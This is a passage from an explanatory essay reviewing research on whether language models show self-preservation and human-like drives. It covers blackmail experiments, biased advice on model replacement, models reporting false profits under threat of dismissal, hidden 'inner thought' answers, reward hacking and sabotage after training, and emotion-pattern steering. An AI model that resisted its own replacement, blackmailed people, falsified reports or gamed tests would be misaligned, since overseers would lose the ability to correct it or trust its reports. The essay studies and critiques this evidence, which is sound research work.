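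In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only producing the drama testers seemed to want. It doesn't rule out imitation, because a model imitating fiction could also write that the situation is real.

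Clear instructions helped less here than in the maths environment. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. But this instruction prohibited only one way of resisting replacement and left the conflict in place, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict by telling the model that the shutdown mattered more than its task.

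### One upgrade judged from both sides

A developer could also ask a model whether it wants to survive, but post-training may have taught it to say no whatever it would do. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistency instead, using 1,000 generated cases in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with a new one. Each case lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system's average is higher by up to five percentage points.

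Each of 23 models judged every case twice with the same scores, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. A sensible adviser might keep the old system when the gain is tiny, since switching takes time and money, but should give the same advice in either role. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommends the system it is playing both times.

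A perfectly consistent model would have a rate of zero. A model that tossed a coin each time would have a rate of 25 per cent (½ × ½), but it would also vote against its own role in 25 per cent of cases. The full results for four models show that most were not just erratic.

| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Upgrades in both roles | Favours its own role both times | Votes against its own role both times |
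|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |

In one case, the new system was better on all three tests, by an average of nearly five points. When gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, played the old system, it recommended keeping itself because the replacement might fit the company's safety and audit rules less well, although nobody had mentioned any such rules. When it played the new system, it answered that the same scores clearly justified the upgrade.

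Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The rates were highest when the new system was only slightly better, and in about half the cases the gap was below two points. As the gap grew, models playing the old system agreed to be replaced more often. The bias therefore appears mostly when the right decision is debatable, as self-interest often does in people.

Migliarini and colleagues also tried a version in which the old system was a known security risk because it wrote unsafe code more often. The rate rose in three of the six models they tested and fell in the other three, but stayed above 30 per cent in all six. A company that consulted its current system about a serious fault could therefore get bad advice.

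### Whether more capable models have higher rates

If intelligence came with a survival drive, more capable models should act to preserve themselves more often. Migliarini and colleagues list each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, which allows a rough check.

| Model | Science test | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85.7% | 77.7% |
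| GPT-5.1-Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 66.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate of all 23 models and Grok 4 Fast has the highest, although they scored almost the same on the science test. The rate averages 42 per cent among the seven models that scored above 80 per cent on the test, and 48 per cent among the seven that scored below 60. Across all the models, science scores and rates have a weak negative correlation of about −0.2, and differences in science scores account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the rates.

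This is good evidence against a simple rule that smarter models protect themselves more. Capability could still have some effect, hidden by differences in how the companies trained their models. OpenAI's rate tripled between GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.2-Chat, while the science score rose by less than five points. A better test would compare models of several sizes that were otherwise trained identically.

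In 2023, however, Perez and colleagues had reported that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). But the study used questionnaires, and a larger model may simply be better at writing what a self-protective machine would say. Answering science questions is also a different skill from planning over long periods, the ability that matters in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments.

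Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate only partly reflects good judgement, since it voted against its own role in almost a quarter of cases. In a further test with real models' published scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger in 51 to 100 per cent of trials, even when the challenger was weaker on the listed tests. Such a model is easy to retire, but it gives poor advice on whether it should be retired. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have overcorrected.

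### Longer reasoning and a neutral judge

Models had lower rates when they reasoned for longer. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 54.8 at the middle one and 37.9 at the highest. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cut its rate from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent.

Longer reasoning made self-preservation less common, which suggests that the bias in these cases was mostly a quick reaction that the models corrected when they compared the scores carefully. If they had reasoned their way to self-preservation, as Omohundro's machines do, longer reasoning should have made it more common. But the cases gave the models no ambitious long-term goal, so a machine of Omohundro's kind would have had little to gain by staying.

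Longer reasoning might also have helped the models recognise the test and hide their bias. Migliarini and colleagues searched the models' outputs for phrases suggesting that they suspected a test, and for most models found such phrases in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs. They then altered the internal activity of two models to suppress the suspicion. If the models had been hiding a bias, their rates of bias should have risen, but one stayed at about 56 per cent and the other fell from 33 to 22 per cent. Two models are a small sample, and the second model's rate already varied a great deal between runs.

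To find out which role caused the inconsistency, the researchers had several models judge the same cases as neutral evaluators. When the gap between the systems was small, the evaluators often kept the old system too, so some of the reluctance to upgrade is ordinary caution. Over all the cases, gpt-oss-20b agreed with its own neutral verdict about 81 per cent of the time when it played the new system, but only 51 per cent when it played the old one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were roughly 80 and 20 per cent. The bias therefore comes mainly from models resisting replacement when they play the old system.

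### Loyalty to a role

The models may nevertheless have been defending a character rather than themselves. In the main experiment, nobody was going to shut the tested model down, whatever it answered. It was only playing the company's payroll system, and in its second role it argued for retiring the system it had just defended. The only constant was that it argued in line with whichever role it had. A barrister can show the same inconsistency, arguing for a landlord one day and a tenant the next, with no personal stake in either case.

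Some prompts encouraged this by telling the model it must speak as the system described. Migliarini and colleagues use "self" to mean the identity a model has in a given context, and they acknowledge that their rate measures choices, not the motives behind them.

If loyalty to a role explains the results, instructions about how to play the role should make a large difference, and raising the stakes for the character should matter less. The researchers added various sentences to the prompts of three models, with these effects on the self-preservation rate:

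| Added to the prompt | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| A warning of immediate shutdown | 78.0% | 23.9% | 50.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| Put the company's benefit before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Willingly accept replacement by a better model | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

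The warning hardly affected one model and lowered the rate in the other two, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of shutdown. Instructions about whose interests to serve had much larger effects in two of the three models, and an instruction to accept replacement had a large effect in all three. Migliarini and colleagues argue that the remaining 32.1 per cent in the first model reflects a robust objective that competes with its instructions. It could equally come from a conflict between the instructions to speak for the old system and to let it go.

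Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version, meaning the same model with some further training, also lowered the rate. One possible explanation, if the models have a goal, is that a similar successor would continue to pursue it. A more mundane explanation is that a modified version of the existing system would probably be easier to install, which weakens the old system's usual justification about switching costs.

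Role-playing is a less obvious explanation when models appear under their own names. With real test scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. This looks more like brand loyalty than a wish to survive, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would be out of service either way.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking models to play a human sales representative for an old system, who would have a product to defend but wouldn't face shutdown. If the inconsistency were just as large, advocacy would be enough to explain it. The neutral evaluator can't settle this because that role removes both the product and the threat of shutdown. On the present evidence, loyalty to a role seems the better explanation for most of the effect. Letting an assistant decide on its own replacement would still be unwise, since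 the company would get biased advice whichever explanation is right.

### Survival pressure and hidden answers

In *Survive at All Costs* (March 2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues made the threat depend on a company's results. They had four models prepare a fictional company's accounts for five successive years, and told the models they would lose the job if the company kept making losses. Each model did this five times. All the reports were accurate for the first two years, when the company was profitable. By the last of the three loss-making years, three of the models reported a false profit in four of their five runs, and the fourth model did so in two.

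The models could do the accounts honestly, so incompetence doesn't explain the false reports. But the danger to the model wasn't the only difference between the profitable and loss-making years. An agent that wanted to please the board might hide a loss even when its own job was safe. Comparing loss-making years with and without the threat of dismissal would show how much the threat contributed.

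In the main part of the study, 20 models answered 1,000 short dilemmas. In each one, an AI system can choose a safe option that may lead to its shutdown or a harmful option that preserves it. The researchers asked for two answers at once, a "superficial thought" to show to users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7 and 68.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in only 2.9 per cent of its hidden answers, but it refused to answer about a third of the dilemmas.

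Lu and colleagues interpret the hidden answers as a sign of concealed risk. However, the format is a strong hint to give a harmful answer, because fictional characters' secret thoughts are usually worse than the ones they admit to. Three small models chose the harmful option in only 4 to 8 per cent of cases when asked for a single answer. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, chose it in 4.1 per cent of those cases, compared with 45.9 per cent of its hidden answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reveal a model's real thoughts, and that their format is effective at making answers harmful.

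They then added a paragraph to the single-answer version to strengthen the preference for survival. A paragraph that stressed the model's mission, and described a shut-down system as useless, raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. Stressing how much good the model did for society raised it only to 14.6 per cent. The mission paragraph also had the largest effect on the other two models. This fits the view that models protect themselves mainly for the sake of a task, although a prompt that calls shutdown a disaster also amounts to an instruction about how to behave.

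Lu and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to self-preserving responses in the three small models. Amplifying it made harmful choices more common, and suppressing it made them rarer. The pattern could help detect or reduce such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a motive, because a model needs some internal representation of self-preservation just to write about a character who is afraid to die. The researchers say they aren't claiming that models have a personality.

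The paper claims that stronger models within a family tend to choose the harmful option more often, but its figures only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 56.4 per cent of its hidden answers, compared with 40.3 per cent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. But among the Llama 3.1 models, the rate rose from 45.9 per cent for the smallest to 64.9 for the middle one and then fell to 41.5 for the largest. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, the middle one had a rate of 1.3 per cent, far below the other two. This study therefore doesn't establish a link between capability and self-preservation either.

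### The quality of the evidence

A model with a survival drive should behave similarly in different tests, but several models did not. GPT-5-Chat's self-preservation rate in Migliarini's cases was 31.8 per cent, lower than most, but it chose the harmful option in Lu's hidden answers more often than any other model. gpt-oss-20b showed the reverse pattern, with 54.8 per cent in Migliarini's cases and 2.4 per cent in Lu's, although it refused more than half of Lu's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in nearly all of Anthropic's runs, while Opus 4.1, a later version, hardly ever chose to preserve itself in Lu's dilemmas. Some variation is expected because the tests differ in many ways, but reversals this large suggest that they don't all measure one stable trait.

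*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 selected studies on properties that might help AI systems escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered enough of that property, and had results that would apply outside the experiment. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible".

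That rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. For self-preservation, it rests on two studies, Anthropic's blackmail experiments and a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model reasoned about protecting its preferences from retraining. Both point towards self-preservation, and both received a cautionary score on all three criteria. The second experiment mainly used one family of models, and the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values.

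Uuk and colleagues conclude that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain the results of both studies. Neither study looked for less obvious forms of self-preservation, such as hiding an ability or gathering resources long before any threat appeared. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and its search ended that August, so it doesn't include Migliarini's or Lu's work. Those studies add many models and cases, but they also use invented scenarios, so they do little to remove the main weakness.

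The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. If anything, this should have made self-preservation look better supported than it is. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to produce fully realistic evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should give a model a real chance to escape just to test whether it would.

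In newer experiments, some models also protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes cases in which models inflated another model's scores or interfered with its shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A drive to preserve itself can't directly explain why a model would do this. The model might be imitating human loyalty or objecting to shutdowns in general, and either could also explain some of what looks like self-preservation when the model itself is at risk.

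Real incidents avoid the problem of invented scenarios, but investigators have to infer the motive afterwards. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Neither aim requires a wish to stay in operation.

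## How training and design can produce human-like drives

Language models did not evolve, so any behaviour that looks like a survival instinct must come from the human writing they were trained on, the rewards used in training, or something engineers built in on purpose.

People often say that these models inherit human motives, which can mean that they can describe those motives, that they act on them in a particular role, or that they have drives, which they act on across many situations. A model with one of the first two abilities may not have the third. Similarly, a novelist who has read a lot about murderers can write a convincing one without wanting to kill anybody. A new recruit at a competitive law firm may start chasing promotion because everyone around her does, and lose interest when she changes jobs. Someone who is ambitious by temperament, however, competes at work, at tennis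 and as a parent.

### Characters learned from human writing

To predict how a story continues, a model needs some grasp of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before any post-training. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he secretly wants himself. The model had David write her a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions. It had learned how ambitious people behave because this helped it predict text, not because anyone had rewarded it for being ambitious. It could learn in the same way how a frightened prisoner begs for his life.

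Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that pretraining gives a model a large cast of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is new. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story. Where post-training leaves the character's traits open, the model fills them in from similar characters in its training data, both humans and fictional machines.

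Some of the details a model fills in are strange. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. The model probably took it from writing about AI takeovers, where the paper-clip machine is a stock example of a machine with alien goals. The model then gave an ordinary, harmless answer to the user's question, so this is evidence that it could express the motive, not that it pursued it.

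Training can also produce a trait that the training examples never mention. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests have later expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this as the model inferring what sort of character would write such code. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent confident that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer, with a 1 per cent chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one half the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34 per cent. After a second, it is about 96 per cent.

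If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the example would not be evidence of malice. Experiments fit this prediction. Models trained on examples that included such a request learned to write the same code without becoming broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that all post-training is this kind of updating, but the arithmetic shows how training on a narrow task could change a model's whole character.

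In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled this spread of bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. This suggests that the extra training brought out a type of character the model had already learned, rather than creating malice from nothing.

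### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion, such as desperation or calm.

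The patterns depended on meaning, not just on particular words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller for a sore back, the patterns changed with the dose even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

The researchers then put the model in a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, where it faces replacement. While the model was working, they strengthened or weakened a pattern by 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's internal activity.

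| Change to the model's internal activity | Runs in which it used blackmail |
|---|---|
| Desperation strengthened | 72% |
| Calm weakened | 66% |
| Desperation weakened | 0% |
| Calm strengthened | 0% |

The patterns therefore affect what the model does, as well as how it describes emotions. Strengthening desperation made its reasoning frantic, and in one run it concluded that a threat was "my only chance to survive". This is closer to a person panicking than to Omohundro's robot working out that it can't play chess while it is off. Weakening nervousness also made blackmail more common, but in those runs the model justified it coolly, as a way of preventing pointless destruction. Strengthening either happiness or sadness made blackmail rarer, so it doesn't simply increase with unpleasant emotions.

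Desperation also had a large effect when nobody was threatening the model. The researchers gave it programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or resort to reward hacking, which means getting credit in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent when they strongly suppressed desperation to about 70 per cent when they strongly amplified it. The pattern therefore seems to represent being under pressure in general, not just facing a threat to the model's existence. In some of these runs the model's written reasoning stayed calm, so someone reading it would have missed the cause.

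A frightened person stays frightened for a while, even if they read something cheerful, but the patterns in Claude mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The model used the same patterns for the user, for fictional characters and for the Assistant. It may reconstruct the Assistant's apparent mood from the earlier conversation whenever it needs to. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. Their results support the view that Claude inherited human concepts of emotion and that these influence how it plays the Assistant, but they are much weaker evidence for a lasting drive.

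The patterns also seem to come largely from pretraining, because they behaved similarly in the pretrained and finished models. Post-training made the patterns for brooding and gloom more active and those for playfulness and enthusiasm less active. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that this shift came from training the Assistant to avoid both flattery and hostility.

When asked how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, the pretrained model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. After post-training, the model said that, if it had something like continuous experience, "there's something unsettling about obsolescence". This is the opposite of what one would expect if pretraining instils a fear of death and post-training suppresses it. However, the pretrained model's indifference may also have been imitation. It called itself "helpful,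 harmless, and honest", a phrase it could have picked up from text about earlier assistants. A single exchange can't establish what either version would do to avoid being withdrawn.

### Changing what models read about machines

If a model bases the Assistant partly on other AI systems it has read about, changing what it reads about AI should change the Assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that the large amount of writing about dangerous AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models that differed only in what they read about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

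One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The documents showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well in similar situations for the other.

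The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents had covered scenarios similar to those in some questions but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

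| What the model read about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, slightly less often than random choice would, which is little evidence of a desire for power. Adding stories about misbehaving AI raised the rate to about 50 per cent, and only in the scenarios the stories covered. Training on text about well-behaved AI lowered it by far more, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. Removing discussion of AI from the training text also lowered the rate, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to make a model's answers somewhat worse.

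All four models then went through the same post-training. Even when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra stories about misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer idea of it.

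Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. The main comparison found the opposite, although Tice and colleagues say that some other ways of adding such documents did cause a lasting increase. The safer conclusion is that training documents affect a model's default assumptions about how an AI assistant behaves. The questions measured those assumptions rather than a drive, since the models only had to pick answers, not act on them.

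This gives designers a way to shape the character. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents during the last tenth of pretraining, so a company would not have to retrain a model from scratch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that removing text about the dangers of AI may make a model less useful to researchers trying to prevent them. Marks and colleagues would like to add characters with traits rare in human fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or modified.

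Training an assistant to deny any unease could backfire. A model might infer from the denials that the Assistant is the sort of person who hides things. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly worry that penalising emotional language would teach a model to conceal the underlying pattern rather than remove it.

### Whether training must produce a love of power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power. The argument is that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model generalises from this, and might come to seek power for its own sake or reason in each new task that power would help. It would eventually seek power in the real world, at humanity's expense.

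Amodei thinks this argument is a plausible story about incentives that has been mistaken for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues a single, narrow goal with complete consistency, but he says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complicated. In his account, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining, and post-training mostly selects among them. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its own methods, which could include seizing power.

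He doesn't find this especially comforting, because a model could take its expectations about itself from science fiction in which machines rebel. It could also decide that it is in a video game and must defeat every other player to win. Or it could have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve. He considers the risk real and hard to deal with, but rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

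Amodei's last example is important because it would remove a safeguard. If a system seeks power only to finish a task, an engineer can give it an easier way to finish, but that won't help if the system is playing a character who loves power. A motive that began as imitation can cause as much damage as any other if the model can act on it and keeps playing the part.

Amodei runs a company with a strong interest in the problem being manageable, and he relies mainly on its research. His objection to inevitability holds even if his theory of characters is incomplete, because the pessimists' generalisation from many tasks to a love of power is uncertain. The theory matters more for his positive claim that the motives will be recognisably human, and Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

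In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a task that Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant one that it strongly dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the person's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pretrained version showed no such bias over 50 variations of the test. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote for another speaker, and only after post-training. The researchers don't think this settles whether a model has goals of its own, separate from those of the Assistant character.

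They also describe how a system could have a drive that none of its characters has. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking for as long as possible. The model might learn to switch from a cheerful character to a mysterious one whenever a conversation slows. Neither character would care how long the user stayed, but the system as a whole would reliably prolong conversations. That drive would come from the reward used in training rather than from the human writing that supplied the characters.

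Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples. Programs that started from random settings used it to learn to play chess and Go better than any human. As companies use more reinforcement learning, the text a model was first trained on may have less influence on its behaviour. Marks and colleagues say their theory did not seem to become less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

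### Sixteen versions of one model

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the same model at successive points in its training to see what reinforcement learning adds. It used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers published many intermediate versions. The model's post-training used example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

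The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 test items, which covered avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for such reasoning, and the researchers counted answers that scored at least 0.5. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty from having so few items.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% range |
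|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise from 38.2 to 46.1 per cent was six answers out of 76, and step 200 was the highest of 13 intermediate points, so some of it is probably chance. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at that step, hardly better than guessing. The decline at the end is more convincing. Between the first version and the last, 13 items stopped eliciting instrumental reasoning and three started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

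The study has several weaknesses. Across all 16 versions, the judges agreed on 69 per cent of answers, so the exact rates are unreliable. The abstract gives significance values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the overall decline, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. All four values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the mismatch is a reason for caution. The researchers also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the later versions may sometimes have been cut off before they reached a plan.

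A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between its first and last versions. The researchers didn't test any versions in between, so nobody knows whether it had the same rise. They say their results apply to one model family and one test, and shouldn't be used as evidence that such training makes systems safe in general.

The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power and survival. They are much weaker evidence against the argument Amodei describes, which concerns training on wide-ranging tasks where power is useful. More computers and influence don't help a model solve an equation when the reward depends only on the answer. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that a model may have become less likely to write down such reasoning without losing the ability to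 produce it.

Rewards that accidentally favour cheating can instead lead to wider misbehaviour. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Sofroniew and colleagues describe, models that learned reward hacking in realistic programming environments went on to fake good behaviour, co-operate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the programming tasks required none of this. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but not when working as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers had first trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad.

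In that experiment, the reward trained the model to cheat, and the broader pattern of behavior seems to have come from what the model had read about cheats. This pattern is closer to a drive than a single plea for survival is, because it spread across quite different activities. It still depended heavily on the setting, just as the recruit stops competing when she changes jobs.

### Curiosity as a reward

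Engineers can also give a machine a drive on purpose, without waiting for it to pick one up from text. Curiosity is the best-known example. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent for finding things it could not yet predict. Deepak Pathak and colleagues developed a widely used version in 2017. As the agent explores, it predicts what it will observe next, and it receives a reward that grows with its mistake:

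reward = η × (predicted observation − actual observation)²

Here η is a constant that sets how much curiosity counts compared with any other reward. The agent gets almost no curiosity reward in a familiar room because it can already predict what it will see there. It gets a large reward for opening a new door, but that reward shrinks as it learns to predict what is behind the door, and it then moves on.

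This makes curiosity useful when other rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for finding the exit of a large maze may wander for a long time without any reward to learn from. Pathak and colleagues let their agent play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game, and it still learned to get more than 30 per cent of the way through the first level.

It also learned to dodge or kill enemies, although nobody rewarded it for staying alive. This is probably because a character that dies returns to the same opening scene, which soon stops being surprising. The engineers had built in one drive, and something like self-preservation emerged as a means of satisfying it, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict.

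The reward has a well-known flaw. If a maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. The table compares the television with a corridor in which each visit halves the agent's prediction error.

| Visit | Error in the corridor | Error at the television | Improvement in the corridor | Improvement at the television |
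|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors should leave the corridor after one visit and watch television static forever. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. The agent then earns reward in the corridor until it has learned what it can, and earns none from the static because its predictions there can't improve. In practice, improvement is harder to measure than error because it is often small and takes many observations to detect.

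As another remedy, Pathak and colleagues also trained their system to work out, from the views before and after each step, what the agent had just done. The agent no longer had to predict details that didn't help with this, such as leaves moving in the wind. This deals with a television that the agent can't influence, but not with one it can control. In a 2018 follow-up study, Yuri Burda, Pathak and others gave agents in a virtual maze a remote control that switched a television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically because the agents could keep getting surprises by pressing the button.

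Human curiosity has some of the same features. People lose interest in what they can predict perfectly, and they sometimes waste hours on things that keep surprising them, such as slot machines. But most people find static boring within seconds, even though it is completely unpredictable. They also care what a question is about. Someone may spend years investigating the fate of a lost ship and have no interest in how the gravel is arranged on their driveway, although they could predict neither. A single formula for surprise leaves out these differences and whatever it feels like to want to know.

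The agent in the maze therefore inherited only the idea that its engineers borrowed from humans. Its curiosity is still closer to a drive than the paper-clip goal Claude took from fiction, because the same reward pushes it towards new things in every room. How much of that tendency remains after training ends and the reward stops depends on the habits the agent has learned.

The origin of curiosity is harder to identify in a language model. An assistant that asks a user how a holiday in Peru went may be imitating polite conversation, or it may have learned that users give higher ratings to assistants that show interest. An experimenter could test for something more like human curiosity by letting the model trade a small part of its score on a task for a fact irrelevant to the task. She would need to repeat the offer in many settings, with the model playing different characters. If the model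 made the trade when playing an astronomer but not when playing a bored clerk, the curiosity would belong to the character rather than the model.

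## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can show how much AI researchers agree about an intelligence explosion or machine drives, and which arguments they have heard, but not whether those arguments are right. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and many respondents have never studied growth models or instrumental convergence.

### The explosion argument since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at top AI venues. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it gave a few hundred of them the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. It asked them how likely they thought this argument was to be "broadly correct".

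*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the October 2023 survey, gives the median answer as "41–60%", or about even odds, all three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread of answers from 2016, which shows little agreement among respondents.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
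| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Only about one researcher in five chose the middle band, "41–60%", and the lowest band was the most common answer. Half put the chance at 40 per cent or less, so the median only just reached the middle band.

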